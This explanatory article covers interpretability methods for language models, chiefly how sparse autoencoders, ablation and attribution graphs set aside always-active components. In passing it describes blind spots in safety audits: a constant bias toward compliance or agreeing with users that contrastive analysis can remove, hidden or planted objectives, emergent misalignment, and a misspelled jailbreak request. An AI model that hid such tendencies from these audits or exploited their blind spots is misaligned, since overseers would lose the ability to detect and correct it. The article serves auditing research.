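# Always-active components that interpretability analyses set aside: dense latents, attention sinks, massive activations, biases and reconstruction error

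## Which parts of a language model are active on every input?

A large language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). Nearly all of today's models are transformers, which are neural networks built as a stack of similar layers. As the layers process text, they produce many intermediate numbers called activations. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a model does from these activations and the model's learned weights.

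Most interpretability explanations concern something specific to an input, such as a pattern of activity that appears when the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Other parts of a model are active whatever the text. A few activation values are enormous on nearly every prompt, one token near the beginning receives most of the attention, and the model adds the same constants, called biases, on every input. The background is the set of components, in a model or in a researcher's decomposition of it, that are active on all or most inputs. Analysts usually filter it out before they look for an explanation.

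### How a transformer works

The model starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer then computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth it is simply the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the update for the widely used Llama models as

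$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i))$$

where $h_i$ is the residual stream before block $i$ and $F_i$ is whatever that block computes. Addition erases nothing. A value that an early block puts into the stream stays there until some later block adds its negative.

Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, using several heads that run in parallel. For every token, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It scores the current token $i$ against each token $j$ up to that point by multiplying the query of $i$ with the key of $j$, and a function called softmax turns the scores $s_{ij}$ into weights:

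$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{w \le i} \exp(s_{iw})}$$

The head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors, multiplied by one more matrix. Since the weights always add up to one, the head must distribute all of its weight among tokens even when no earlier token is relevant. Elhage and colleagues stress, however, that where a head attends is separable from what it moves, because queries and keys determine the first and values determine the second. A head can therefore place almost all of its weight on one token and still move almost nothing if that token's value vector is small.

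The other block is the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block), which works on each token separately. Its classic form is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sigma(xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices of learned weights, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are bias vectors, which do not depend on $x$.

Before each block, the model also normalises the residual stream. Llama uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of the number of dimensions. This keeps the numbers in a manageable range, but when one entry is gigantic, the others nearly vanish. For example, RMSNorm turns (1000, 1, 1, 1) into roughly (2, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002). As a result, two tokens with quite different content but the same giant entry give the next block almost the same input.

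### Sparse dictionaries, circuits and ablation

On the standard view, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to explain a model in terms of its neurons. Many researchers therefore train a second, smaller network to break activations into parts that are easier to interpret. The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rebuilds an activation vector from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, or a "feature" by many authors.

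Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the reconstruction as a decoder bias plus a weighted sum of directions. Adding the part that the reconstruction misses gives the full SAE equation:

$$x = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

The vector $x$ is the activation at one token. The decoder bias $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the same for every input once training ends. Each latent has a fixed direction $d_i$ and an activation $f_i(x)$, which is zero for most latents on most tokens. The last term, $\varepsilon(x)$, is the reconstruction error, which *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) defines as the original activation minus the SAE's output. Because of this definition, the equation holds exactly no matter how poorly the SAE reconstructs $x$.

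Training an SAE is a compromise between keeping the reconstruction error small and keeping the active latents few or weak. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent in the largest SAE fired most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

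Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder is a sparse dictionary, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input. Its latents stand in for a step of the model's computation, so it is useful for tracing how one latent influences another.

A chain of such influences that produces a particular behaviour is a circuit. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2025) builds circuits out of latents instead of neurons or whole attention heads. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) draws an attribution graph for a single prompt. It replaces the model's MLP blocks with transcoder latents and adds the reconstruction errors back, so that the outputs match the original model's exactly on that prompt. It also freezes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. The direct effect of one latent on another is then linear, equal to the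 source latent's activation times a connecting weight. The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the outputs and the errors. An error node has arrows going out but none coming in, so an analyst can't trace an influence back past it.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the error terms are specific to one input, so the rebuilt model is guaranteed to match the original only on that input. Researchers therefore test a proposed circuit by intervening on the model itself, most simply by ablation, which means overwriting a component and measuring how the output changes. Zero ablation sets the component to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs.

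Zero ablation and mean ablation can give opposite results. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) set four unusually large activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, and the model's predictions collapsed. When they set the same four activations to their averages, performance barely changed. The model depends on these values, but they hardly vary, so replacing them with their averages changes almost nothing. Someone who ran only the mean ablation could easily and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use these activations.

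### Five background components

**Dense latents.** SAE latents are meant to fire rarely, and most do. The dictionaries that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses for Google's Gemma-2-2B have about 16,000 latents per layer. Around 100 are active on each token, so an average latent fires on roughly 0.6% of tokens. Some fire far more often. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense when it is active on more than 10% of tokens. A dense latent's activation still varies from token to token, and people disagree about whether it carries information or is a by-product of training.

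**Massive activations** are single numbers in the residual stream that are far larger than the others. Sun, Chen and colleagues loosely define them as activations with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four in a hidden state of about 40,000 numbers. The largest was around 2,000, and the median was 0.2. All four were in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

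An **attention sink** is a token that receives a large share of the attention although it has little meaning. It is usually the first token, often a marker that opens every text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt, almost 80% of all attention in Llama 405B goes to that marker. The paper counts a head as a sink head if its average attention to the first token exceeds 0.3. A common explanation, set out in *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, is that softmax forces the attention weights to add up to one, so surplus attention collects on a token where it does little harm. Sinks and massive activations are separable, though they tend to occur at the same tokens and researchers have often treated them as one phenomenon. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained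 models with a different normalisation, the massive activations largely disappeared but the sinks stayed.

A **bias term** is a learned vector that the model adds regardless of the input, like $b_1$ and $b_2$ in the MLP formula. SAEs also have biases. Many language models lack some or all bias terms, and the equations that Sun, Canziani and colleagues give for Llama contain none. A model without explicit biases can still have constant terms. Elhage and colleagues note that one can fold any bias into the ordinary weights by reserving a dimension that always equals one, so if a network can keep some activation fixed, that activation can serve as a bias. Massive activations are the obvious candidate, and sinks may do something similar within attention. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) compares sinks to biases on the keys, which store surplus attention and contribute little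 to the output.

**Reconstruction error.** The term $\varepsilon(x)$ is present at every token, though its value varies. Engels and colleagues call it the "dark matter" of SAEs. It can carry much of a model's computation. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) compared four transcoder designs by the share of influence from the prompt's tokens to the output that passes only through nodes an analyst can inspect. The best design scored 0.617, so nearly two fifths of the influence passed through at least one error node.

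Massive activations, attention sinks and the model's own biases are part of the model itself. Dense latents, the decoder bias and the reconstruction error exist only once a researcher fits a dictionary to the model's activations, and a different dictionary would divide the same activation differently.

### Four properties that people run together

"Always on" can mean that a component is active often, that its value is constant, that it is large, or that nobody can explain it. No component in the table has all four properties.

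| Component | Active often? | Constant in value? | Large? | Unexplained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias term | Yes, at every token | Yes, strictly | Not necessarily | No, its value is a known parameter |
| Massive activation | In nearly every input, but at few tokens | Nearly | Yes, about 1,000 times the median or more | No, its place and value are easy to find |
| Attention sink | In nearly every input, in many heads | Its key nearly is; the attention it gets varies | Large attention weight, small value vector | Partly; its purpose is in dispute |
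| Dense latent | Yes, on more than 10% of tokens | No | Sometimes | Partly; some have a clear reading |
| Reconstruction error | Yes, at every token | No | Depends on the dictionary | Yes, by definition |

Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B was nearly constant across 100 text sequences, with an average of 2,556.8 and a standard deviation of 141, or about 5.5% of the average. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviation was closer to 1% of the average. For an ordinary activation in the 7B model, near the median, the standard deviation was larger than the average. A dense latent varies more like the ordinary activation than the massive one, and subtracting its average leaves all of that variation in place.

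Whether an activation is constant depends on whether it is compared across texts or across tokens. A massive activation at the first token hardly changes from one text to another, but the first token differs enormously from every other token in the same text. A nearly constant number can therefore produce most of the variance measured over all tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports how much of the variance lies along the first principal component, the single direction along which activations vary most. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 97%, and it fell to 3% when the first position was left out. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it stayed at 99.7% without the first position, so the first token alone does not explain the dominance of this direction in that model.

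A dominant direction can also make an SAE look better than it is. SAEs are usually scored by the percentage of variance they reconstruct, so if one direction accounts for nearly all the variance, the score mostly reflects how well the SAE reconstructs that direction. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, which is where most of what distinguishes one text from another should be.

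### Why remove the background, and why object?

Analysts remove always-active components partly because a component with the same value on two prompts cannot by itself explain why a model answers one and refuses the other. Such a component also cancels out in a contrastive analysis, which explains a behaviour by the difference in activations between two sets of inputs. Removing components also reduces the amount of material to analyse. Ameisen and colleagues report that a graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, and that their default pruning leaves about a tenth of the nodes but loses 20% of the behaviour explained.

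Removing a dominant direction can also improve interpretability tools. Researchers often rank latents by how much damage ablating each one does, then study the top of the list. In models with a dominant direction, most of the latents on this list depend on the particular training run. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs repeatedly on the same data and found that, on average, 47 of the 50 most important latents in GPT-2 had no counterpart in another run. They then removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, so its contribution was not discarded. In the affected models, this raised the share of top latents that recurred across runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

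A safety auditor judging whether a model is fit to deploy may instead want to know what the model does on both prompts, including anything it does on every prompt. Suppose training had given the model a standing tendency, such as a slight lean towards agreeing with the user, and a constant component carried it. Subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on the other would then remove the tendency the auditor was looking for. This case is hypothetical, but the ablations in LLaMA2-7B establish its premise that a model can depend heavily on a value that hardly changes.

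For reconstruction error, a real case supports the objection. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written in scrambled capitals and misspellings to slip past its safeguards. The model refused, and the attribution graph showed active refusal-related latents where the reply began. But nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. They suggest that the odd spelling was the cause, since a transcoder reconstructs unusual text poorly. If so, the method would work poorly on requests disguised this way, which are among the inputs an audit most needs to cover.

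## How do standard analyses remove the constant part?

Reconstruction error is missing from an explanation because the dictionary failed to capture it, but analysts remove most of the other background on purpose. They exclude certain tokens when they train a dictionary, skip latents that fire too often, subtract the activations on one prompt from those on another, and hold parts of the model fixed while they trace the rest. Each step makes the analysis easier or cleaner but hides something slightly different.

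### Training a dictionary without special tokens and averages

Some of the background is removed before an SAE is trained. Gemma Scope is a collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and several of the studies below use it. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) excluded from its training data the activations on tokens that mark the start and end of a text, and on the padding that evens out the lengths of texts in a batch. They also excluded these tokens when they evaluated the trained SAEs, as did McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) in *Gemma Scope 2*, the successor for Gemma 3.

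The mask is probably there because massive activations tend to sit at the opening marker. SAE training minimises squared error, so a 1% error on an entry 1,000 times larger than its neighbours adds a million times as much to the loss as a 1% error on one of them. Without the mask, much of the training would go toward reproducing one nearly constant vector.

The drawback is that the SAE is never trained on activations from the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, even though the model's other tokens still attend to it. The SAE's latents may be meaningless at that position, and the published scores don't measure how poorly it reconstructs the activations there.

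The mask also affects frequency counts. McDougall and colleagues counted how often each latent fires over 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, again without special tokens. A latent that fired on every text's opening marker and nowhere else would get a frequency of zero. Even with the marker included, it would fire on only one token in 1,024, or about 0.1%, so it would look rare despite being active in every text.

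Chat models use further special tokens, such as those that open the user's and the assistant's turns. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares a base model with its chat-tuned version and finds that most of the latents its tests rate as truly specific to the chat model fire mainly on these template tokens. Masking every special token would have removed much of the difference between the two models.

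SAEs also set the average activation apart from everything else. During training, Lieberum and colleagues subtract the decoder bias from the activation before the encoder reads it:

$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

The encoder in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025) likewise reads the activation minus a learned bias, so the latents can represent how each activation deviates from what all activations have in common, without having to reproduce the common part. After training, Lieberum and colleagues fold the subtraction into the encoder bias, which becomes $b_{\mathrm{enc}} - W_{\mathrm{enc}}b_{\mathrm{dec}}$. This doesn't change the encoder's output, but the released SAE no longer has a separate subtraction step.

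The constant stays in the reconstruction, because the decoder adds $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ back, but it doesn't appear in the list of latents, which is what people read. If fine-tuning adds the same vector $\delta$ to all of a model's activations, a new SAE can add $\delta$ to its decoder bias and leave everything else alone, since $(x + \delta) - (b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \delta) = x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}$. Every latent then fires exactly as before, and the reconstruction error is the same. An analyst who compared the old SAE's latents with the new one's would conclude that nothing had happened. If the analyst instead ran the old SAE on the new activations, $\delta$ would show up in the latents, the error, or both.

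The usual accuracy score for SAEs also uses the mean activation as its baseline. Lieberum and colleagues divide the SAE's squared error by the error of always predicting the mean, so a dictionary that reproduced only the mean would score no better than having no dictionary.

McDougall and colleagues add another always-active term to some of their transcoders, a "skip connection" that multiplies the MLP's input by a learned matrix and adds the result to the output:

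$$\hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + W_{\mathrm{skip}}x$$

The skip matrix $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ improves the reconstruction and lets the latents represent the nonlinear part of what the MLP does. But it applies to every token and isn't sparse. If an MLP passes some signal straight through on all inputs, this large matrix, which nobody labels, may now carry that signal instead of the latents.

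### Discarding latents that fire often

Frequency filters are the most direct way of removing the background. *ContextBench* (2025) is a benchmark for methods that rewrite a text so that it activates a chosen latent. Its 205 latents come from SAEs for Gemma and Llama models, and the selection discarded any latent active on more than 2% of tokens or on fewer than 0.001%, to avoid "always-on or never-on cases" that would be hard to interpret. A 2% ceiling is five times stricter than the 10% at which Sun and colleagues start to call a latent dense. There is some evidence behind the worry about interpretability. McDougall and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each latent and then use it to predict where the latent fires, and the explanations worked slightly less well for frequent latents. (Their training also penalises high frequencies, strongly enough to eliminate latents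 above 10%.)

Safety audits tend to weight latents by frequency instead of setting a ceiling. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests whether an auditor can recover politically sensitive facts from Chinese models that avoid or misstate them. For each question, it takes the latents active on the tokens that open the assistant's turn and scores them in the style of TF-IDF, a document-search formula that gives a word less weight the more common it is across all documents. The score uses each latent's average activation and frequency on 5 million tokens of ordinary text, and the auditor sees only latents that score above zero.

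*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) runs similar audits on models trained to keep a secret. It uses published frequencies for the Gemma models' latents and drops latents with an activation below 3. The main constraint was the auditor, a small language model that did poorly when given descriptions of more than 50 latents at once.

In *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, the SAE tool filters latents by meaning. It takes the 50 strongest latents at each token, has Claude Haiku 4.5 discard those whose labels are low-level or syntactic, and drops any token whose remaining latents don't form a coherent group (a score below 0.4). A dense latent can easily rank among the 50 strongest and then be discarded because of its label, particularly if it fires on so many things that the label is vague.

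These filters all assume that a latent active nearly everywhere contributes little to a specific finding. That is often right, but such a latent can still carry information in how strongly it fires. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) ranked latents in Gemma-2-2B by how much more often they fired on refused prompts than on benign ones, over 86,000 prompts. One of the top latents fired on 69% of refused prompts and 41% of benign ones, yet its activation was only 0.3 higher on the refused prompts. Of 13 latents that earlier tests had confirmed as relevant to safety, six fired more often on refused prompts but slightly more strongly on benign ones. Because of such mismatches between frequency and strength, the paper stopped ranking latents by frequency alone. The 69% and 41% are shares of prompts, so they can't be compared with ContextBench's 2% of tokens.

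*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders* uses a crosscoder, a single sparse dictionary trained on the activations of two models at once. Latents specific to one model fired more often than latents the two models shared. Part of this difference is an artefact, since crosscoders are known to favour frequent latents when they represent what is specific to one model. Still, a frequency ceiling would also be a problem for model comparisons, because it would most affect the latents they are meant to find.

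### Subtracting one prompt from another

Contrastive analysis removes the constant part by subtraction, so it doesn't need a frequency threshold. For example, in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) get steering directions for refusal by contrasting text that begins a refusal with text that begins a compliant answer. Ameisen and colleagues paired prompts about a known person (Michael Jordan) with prompts about an invented one ("Michael Batkin") to find the latents that keep the model from answering. Contrasts take little compute and narrow millions of latents down to the few that differ.

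In a toy example of what these analyses can miss, a model computes a refusal score $s = c + v$ and refuses when $s$ is above 0. The variable part $v$ is +2 on harmful requests and −2 on harmless ones. The constant part $c$ is the same on all requests. We can compare a model with $c = 0$ to one with $c = -3$ on a set of requests that is half harmful and half harmless.

| | $c = 0$ | $c = -3$ |
|---|---|---|
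| Score on harmful requests | +2, refuses | −1, complies |
| Score on harmless requests | −2, complies | −5, complies |
| Harmful score minus harmless score | 4 | 4 |
| Change in harmful score when $v$ is set to its mean | −2 | −2 |
| Change in harmful score when $c$ is set to zero | 0 | +3, now refuses |

The model with $c = -3$ never refuses. Yet in both models the contrast between request types is 4, and mean-ablating $v$ lowers the harmful score by 2. An analyst would therefore draw the same circuit for both, with $v$ detecting harm and driving refusal. That circuit is correct but leaves out $c$, the only difference between the models. To find that difference, the analyst has to set $c$ to something other than its own mean.

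Anyone who sent a few harmful requests to the model with $c = -3$ would notice that it complies. An analyst who counted refusals instead of measuring scores would notice too, since removing $v$ stops the $c = 0$ model from refusing but doesn't change the other model's decisions. But a model with $c = -1.9$ refuses every harmful request, with a score of 0.1, so it passes the behavioural test. It also passes both internal analyses, yet an odd wording that lowered $v$ by 0.2 would make it comply.

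### Subtracting one model from another

Comparing two models on the same prompt instead removes $v$, which the models share, and leaves only the constant difference between them. Subtracting the score of the $c = 0$ model from that of the $c = -3$ model gives −3 on every request.

Several studies of fine-tuned models work this way. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) investigates why GPT-4o starts to misbehave on unrelated questions after training on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code or wrong health advice. The researchers measured how much the average activation of each of 2.1 million latents rose after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 that rose most. They then added each of these latents' directions to the model's activations to see which ones caused misbehaviour, and narrowed them to ten. The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, which was active on quotations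 from morally questionable characters. Its rise perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones, and the top latents were consistent enough that a single prompt could suffice to tell the models apart. This suggests that the shift is present across prompts, so a contrast between prompts could easily remove it.

The ranking can also miss latents that fine-tuning weakens, because it sorts by the largest increase. If a latent that promotes refusal fired on every prompt before fine-tuning and was weakened by it, that latent would be at the bottom of the list. The toy model's change from $c = 0$ to $c = -3$ could well look like this.

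*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeats this kind of comparison on four models. Only 7–27% of latents shifted under either harmful or harmless fine-tuning, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the total shift. The researchers picked about 30 latents per model for steering. This method leaves out the 73–93% that didn't shift, including any behind undesirable things the model was already doing before fine-tuning.

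A comparison between models depends on the quality of its reference model. Wu and Che use a panel of four reference models. They train one shared dictionary on the panel, express a fifth model's activations in terms of it, and then train a second dictionary on whatever the shared one fails to reconstruct. They planted three odd objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in each of two target models, and in all six cases the planted objective was the second dictionary's top latent. The method uses a remainder that other analyses would discard. It can't flag a defect that all the models have, though, because the shared dictionary would have learned to reconstruct it.

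### Choosing a value for an ablated component

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the component. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure a component's importance as the gap in performance between the ablated model and the full one. They distinguish two ways that ablation can do damage. The first is deletion, where later layers lose information about the current input. The second is spoofing, where the replacement value gives later layers false information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or ends up in a state it never reached in training. An importance score should capture only deletion, and the usual methods differ in how much spoofing they cause.

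Zero ablation is the simplest method. It needs no reference data and removes the component's whole contribution, including the constant part. However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* acknowledges that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for the model. It uses zero ablation in its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation as a check. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) adds that a zero can be unusual enough to send a "strong idiosyncratic signal".

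Mean ablation avoids much of this. The mean is a reasonable estimate of a component's output when the current input is unknown, and keeping that average output gives later layers roughly their usual input. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried both methods and found zero ablation too aggressive because it required keeping more components to preserve performance. But the mean can be a value that never occurs. In the toy model, $v$ is always +2 or −2, and its mean is 0.

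Resampling deals with that problem by copying the component's value from another, randomly chosen input, so each replacement is a value the model actually produces. *Circuit Breaking* mentions this as a possible improvement on its own use of zeros and means. However, the copied value carries information about the other input, which may contradict everything else the model has computed. A refinement called counterfactual ablation takes the value from an input that differs only in the detail under study, but researchers have to construct such inputs for each task.

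Li and Janson also propose optimal ablation, which searches for the constant that does the least damage to the model's performance. They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives something away, and the model must name John as the recipient. They used counterfactual ablation as the benchmark because they consider it the best of the earlier methods where it is possible.

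| Method | Replacement value | Effect of ablating a constant component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Can be large | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | Average over inputs | None | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resampling | Value from a random input | None | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual | Value from a matched input | None | 1 | 88.9% |
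| Optimal | Constant with the lowest loss | None | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, about nine tenths of the damage measured under zero ablation came from setting the component to zero, not from losing its information. Under mean ablation, the replacement value caused a smaller share of the damage, two thirds.

The third column of the table extends the LLaMA2-7B result for mean ablation to other methods. If a component has the value $k$ on every input, a value taken from another input is also $k$, and so is the best constant replacement. Its importance is therefore zero under every method in the table except zero ablation, which is the crudest but the only one that can detect $c$. A score of zero suits Li and Janson's aim of measuring what a component conveys about the input, because a constant conveys nothing. Someone studying constants, however, has a reason to run zero ablation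 despite its faults, and then to measure how much of the effect is spoofing.

What counts as constant also depends on which inputs are averaged. *Circuit Breaking* averages over the training set, whereas *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* averages over altered inputs from the task it studies. A component that signals "this is arithmetic" hardly varies across a set of arithmetic problems, so replacing its output with the mean over those problems preserves the signal, and the analysis won't list the component. Using a mean over all kinds of text would remove the signal and reveal its importance.

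### Ablating many components at once

Circuit discovery applies these replacements to nearly the whole model. The aim is to find the smallest set of connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task while everything else is ablated. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, learn a mask $z_{ji}$ for each connection (or "edge") from component $j$ to component $i$. Where the mask is 1, component $i$ receives $j$'s real output $y_j$. Where it is 0, it receives $\tilde{y}_j$, the output on a corrupted version of the prompt, for example one with different names. They prefer this to zeros because the sums that reach each component stay within the range the model is used to. The total input to component $i$ can be rearranged:

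$$\sum_j \big[z_{ji}\,y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\big] = \sum_j \tilde{y}_j + \sum_j z_{ji}\,(y_j - \tilde{y}_j)$$

The mask multiplies only the difference between the two prompts, so anything they have in common reaches component $i$ regardless of the mask's value. Because the method favors small circuits, it tends to drop edges whose values are the same on both prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues found circuits in CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code, that use 0.04% of its edges and match the full model's performance on a logic task. Those edges carry what distinguishes one logic problem from another, but the result doesn't show that the model could do logic with the other 99.96% switched off, because the other edges were still carrying the corrupted prompt's activations.

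The number of possible ablations creates a different problem. Suppose ablating three components one at a time changes the score for the right answer by +6, −4 and −2. If the effects add up, ablating all three together changes nothing, and the circuit can leave them out even though each one matters. Thousands of components allow an enormous number of such combinations, and a search that optimises for a small circuit with the right output will tend to find them. In small transformers trained to have mostly zero weights, pruning even found a circuit for the nonsense task of completing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The circuit had about 30 nodes and was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. In the same models, zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation,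 the reverse of what *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits* found, so neither method is reliably stricter.

The suggested remedy is to ablate subsets of the components outside the circuit instead of all of them at once. If the excluded components don't matter, ablating any subset of them should be harmless. Testing random subsets would soon expose the +6 in the example. A stricter test searches adversarially for the subset that does the most damage. This search needs limits, because if it can choose a new subset for each input, it can exploit noise and make a correct circuit fail. One solution is to use a single subset for a whole batch of inputs.

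Normalisation can also inflate a pruned model's performance. Removing most components shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation step scales it up more and turns a weak push towards the right answer into a strong one. Researchers can prevent this by reusing the scaling factors from the unpruned model. When they tried this, the circuits were much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in another.

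### Freezing attention and normalisation

Ameisen and colleagues freeze the same scaling factors, along with the attention weights, to keep the effects in their attribution graphs linear. As a result, the graphs can't explain why the model attends where it does. When asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered B. The graph attributes this answer to a latent that fires on tokens following "(b)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information influenced the answer by directing attention. The researchers separately found three latents that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions confirmed that these play a crucial role. They write that in many other cases the limitation leaves their graphs "essentially useless". The limitation also applies to attention sinks, since the graphs treat the attention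 that sinks receive as fixed.

Freezing the denominators hides the main way a massive activation could affect everything else. In the earlier example of the vector (1000, 1, 1, 1), RMSNorm shrinks the small entries to about 0.002. If the 1,000 were set to zero and the denominator recalculated, each small entry would become about 1.15, more than 500 times larger. With the denominator frozen, they stay at 0.002. The graph would therefore include the giant entry's direct contribution but not its effect on the other three. Experiments on the real model don't automatically correct for such omissions. When Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing latents in the model, they kept the attention patterns fixed there too.

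### Pruning the graph

Even a frozen graph is too big to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take the absolute strength of every arrow and rescale the arrows into each node so that they add up to one. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on each other node along paths of any length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

They rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones until these account for about 80% of the total. Then they prune the edges between the remaining nodes, keeping about 98% of the influence that is left. Pruning typically reduces the number of edges about 500-fold. For one prompt about an acronym, raising the node threshold from 80% to 95% increased the graph from 55 nodes to 236. They describe the thresholds as arbitrary and chosen by hand to keep graphs readable.

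This step removes nodes whose effects are weak on the given prompt. An effect spread over hundreds of nodes can therefore disappear completely, even if it is substantial in total. A strong constant component is kept if it has a node, but biases don't have nodes.

The researchers remove strong constants later, when they turn the pruned graph into a diagram. They intentionally leave out parts that are "boring" but necessary, such as latents for "this is a math problem" in a graph about addition. For now they choose these parts by judgement. They suggest that one systematic way would be to compare a family of similar prompts and exclude the latents that are present on all of them. If $c$ in the toy model were a latent, that rule would delete it from the diagrams of both models, even though $c$ is the reason one of the models never refuses.

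## Are dense latents noise or signal?

Researchers lose nothing by discarding dense latents, which fire on a large share of tokens, if those latents are noise. Dense latents could be a by-product of SAE training, or they could correspond to something the language model itself represents on most tokens. Early work explained at least some of them as a by-product. Later experiments traced most of them to real structure in the model's activations, but researchers still don't know what more than half of them do.

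### Early findings in GPT-2 small

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a team at OpenAI manually examined the densest latents in several SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small. The same few latents appeared repeatedly, even though the SAEs differed in size and training. The two densest tracked position. One fired on about 40% of tokens and was more active later in the text. The other fired on about 35% and was more active on early tokens, except the first. Another latent had an activation of about 14.7 at the first token and much smaller, seemingly meaningless values elsewhere. A fourth fired on about 20% of tokens, most strongly in repetitive text such as lists of dates or chess notation, but when the team checked random tokens on which it fired, they usually saw no connection to repetition.

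Several of the densest latents were also paired with a second latent that pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction. In each pair, the latent that fired less often always looked uninterpretable. The team conjectured that failed optimisation produced these pairs, with the main latent firing where it shouldn't and the other cancelling the mistake.

They also found that SAEs trained on GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream learned many dense latents when allowed 512 active latents per token. These dense latents were noticeably harder to interpret. With so many active latents, an SAE can reconstruct activations well by learning the directions along which activations vary most and using them on nearly every token. This kind of density does depend on how researchers configure the SAE.

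Such findings affected engineering choices. When the interpretability company Goodfire trained an SAE on Llama-3-8B in 2024, it considered two newer designs. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ strongest latents on each token, and JumpReLU SAEs set each latent to zero unless it exceeds its own learned threshold. In *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, Goodfire explains that it stayed with an older design partly because both newer ones seemed to have some very high-frequency latents.

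Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith (2025), of Google DeepMind, gave a more systematic reason to be suspicious of dense latents in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*. In SAEs of every sparsity they tried, latents that activated more often tended to score lower on interpretability. A latent's score was the rank correlation between its true activations and those a language model predicted from a written explanation of the latent.

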